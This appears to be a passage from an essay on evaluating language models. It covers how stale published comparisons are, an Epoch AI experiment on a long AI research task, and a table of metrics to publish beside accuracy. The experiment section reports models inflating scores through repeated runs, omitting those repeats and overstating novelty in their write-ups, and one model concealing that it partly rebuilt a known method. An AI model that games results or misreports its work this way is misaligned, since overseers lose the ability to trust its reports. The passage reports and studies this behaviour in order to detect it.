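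Research often appears too late to describe current models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 68.7% of the publications tested models that were at least a year old. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of an April 2026 paper concluding that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. That paper tested only GPT-4o, which came out in 2024.

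Some results stay valid longer than others. The share of references that a model invents can change with the next release, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation will distort rewards for stated probabilities in any model trained with it.

### Overstated results on a long task

Most tests of the four properties use questions that take minutes at most. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment with a much longer task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as SDPO, which human researchers had recently published and which teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO or had internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

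Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. If a useless method's scores vary randomly around the baseline, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above it on average. In the transcripts, both models recognized that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods as more novel than they were.

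Owen and Bye say the write-ups misled mostly by omission and weren't directly untrue. Checking each claim separately could therefore give the write-ups a good factuality score. A better test compares the write-up with the full record of the work and counts the important results it leaves out. Researchers compare a short answer with its chain of thought in much the same way.

The record can also show that a model has seen the solution in training. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, got the highest score on the task by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched for "SDPO" in the code it had been given but never mentioned the method in its account. The experiment covered only one task and a few models, so it can't show how common such omissions are or whether reinforcement learning causes them.

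### Numbers to publish beside accuracy

A few metrics would cover all four properties. Developers could collect most of them by asking a model each question several times and in several versions.

| Property | Numbers to publish |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | pass@1 |
| Logical consistency | pass^4 across reworded versions of each question; share of claim–negation pairs with contradictory answers; share of answers that contradict their chain of thought |
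| Factuality | Right, wrong and declined answers as shares of all factual questions, without search |
| Calibration | Brier score; AUROC; average confidence in wrong answers |
| Adversarial robustness | Share of right answers that become wrong, and of wrong answers that become right, after misleading text and after a user's objection |

The Brier score can improve just because accuracy has risen, so the calibration row also includes AUROC and confidence in wrong answers. The robustness figures need a baseline for how often the model changes its answer when neutrally asked to answer again. For long tasks, developers should add the share of write-ups that leave out an important failure or repeated run.

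These numbers mean little without the exact model version, test date, prompts, token limit, tools and grader. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Developers should also publish the raw responses. Ten of the fifteen models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* were unavailable by mid-July 2026, and much of its analysis can still be checked only because the raw outputs still exist.

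The tests also need enough questions. With 1,000 questions, a 10% error rate has a standard error of about one point, so a rise to 14% would stand out. The AIME benchmark for a given year has only 30 problems, so a score of 80% can have a standard error of about seven points. Drawing more responses per problem doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few problems.

Developers usually keep the version of a model from just before reinforcement learning. If they also published these measurements for that version, outsiders could see how much each property changed during reinforcement learning, even if the developers never released it.
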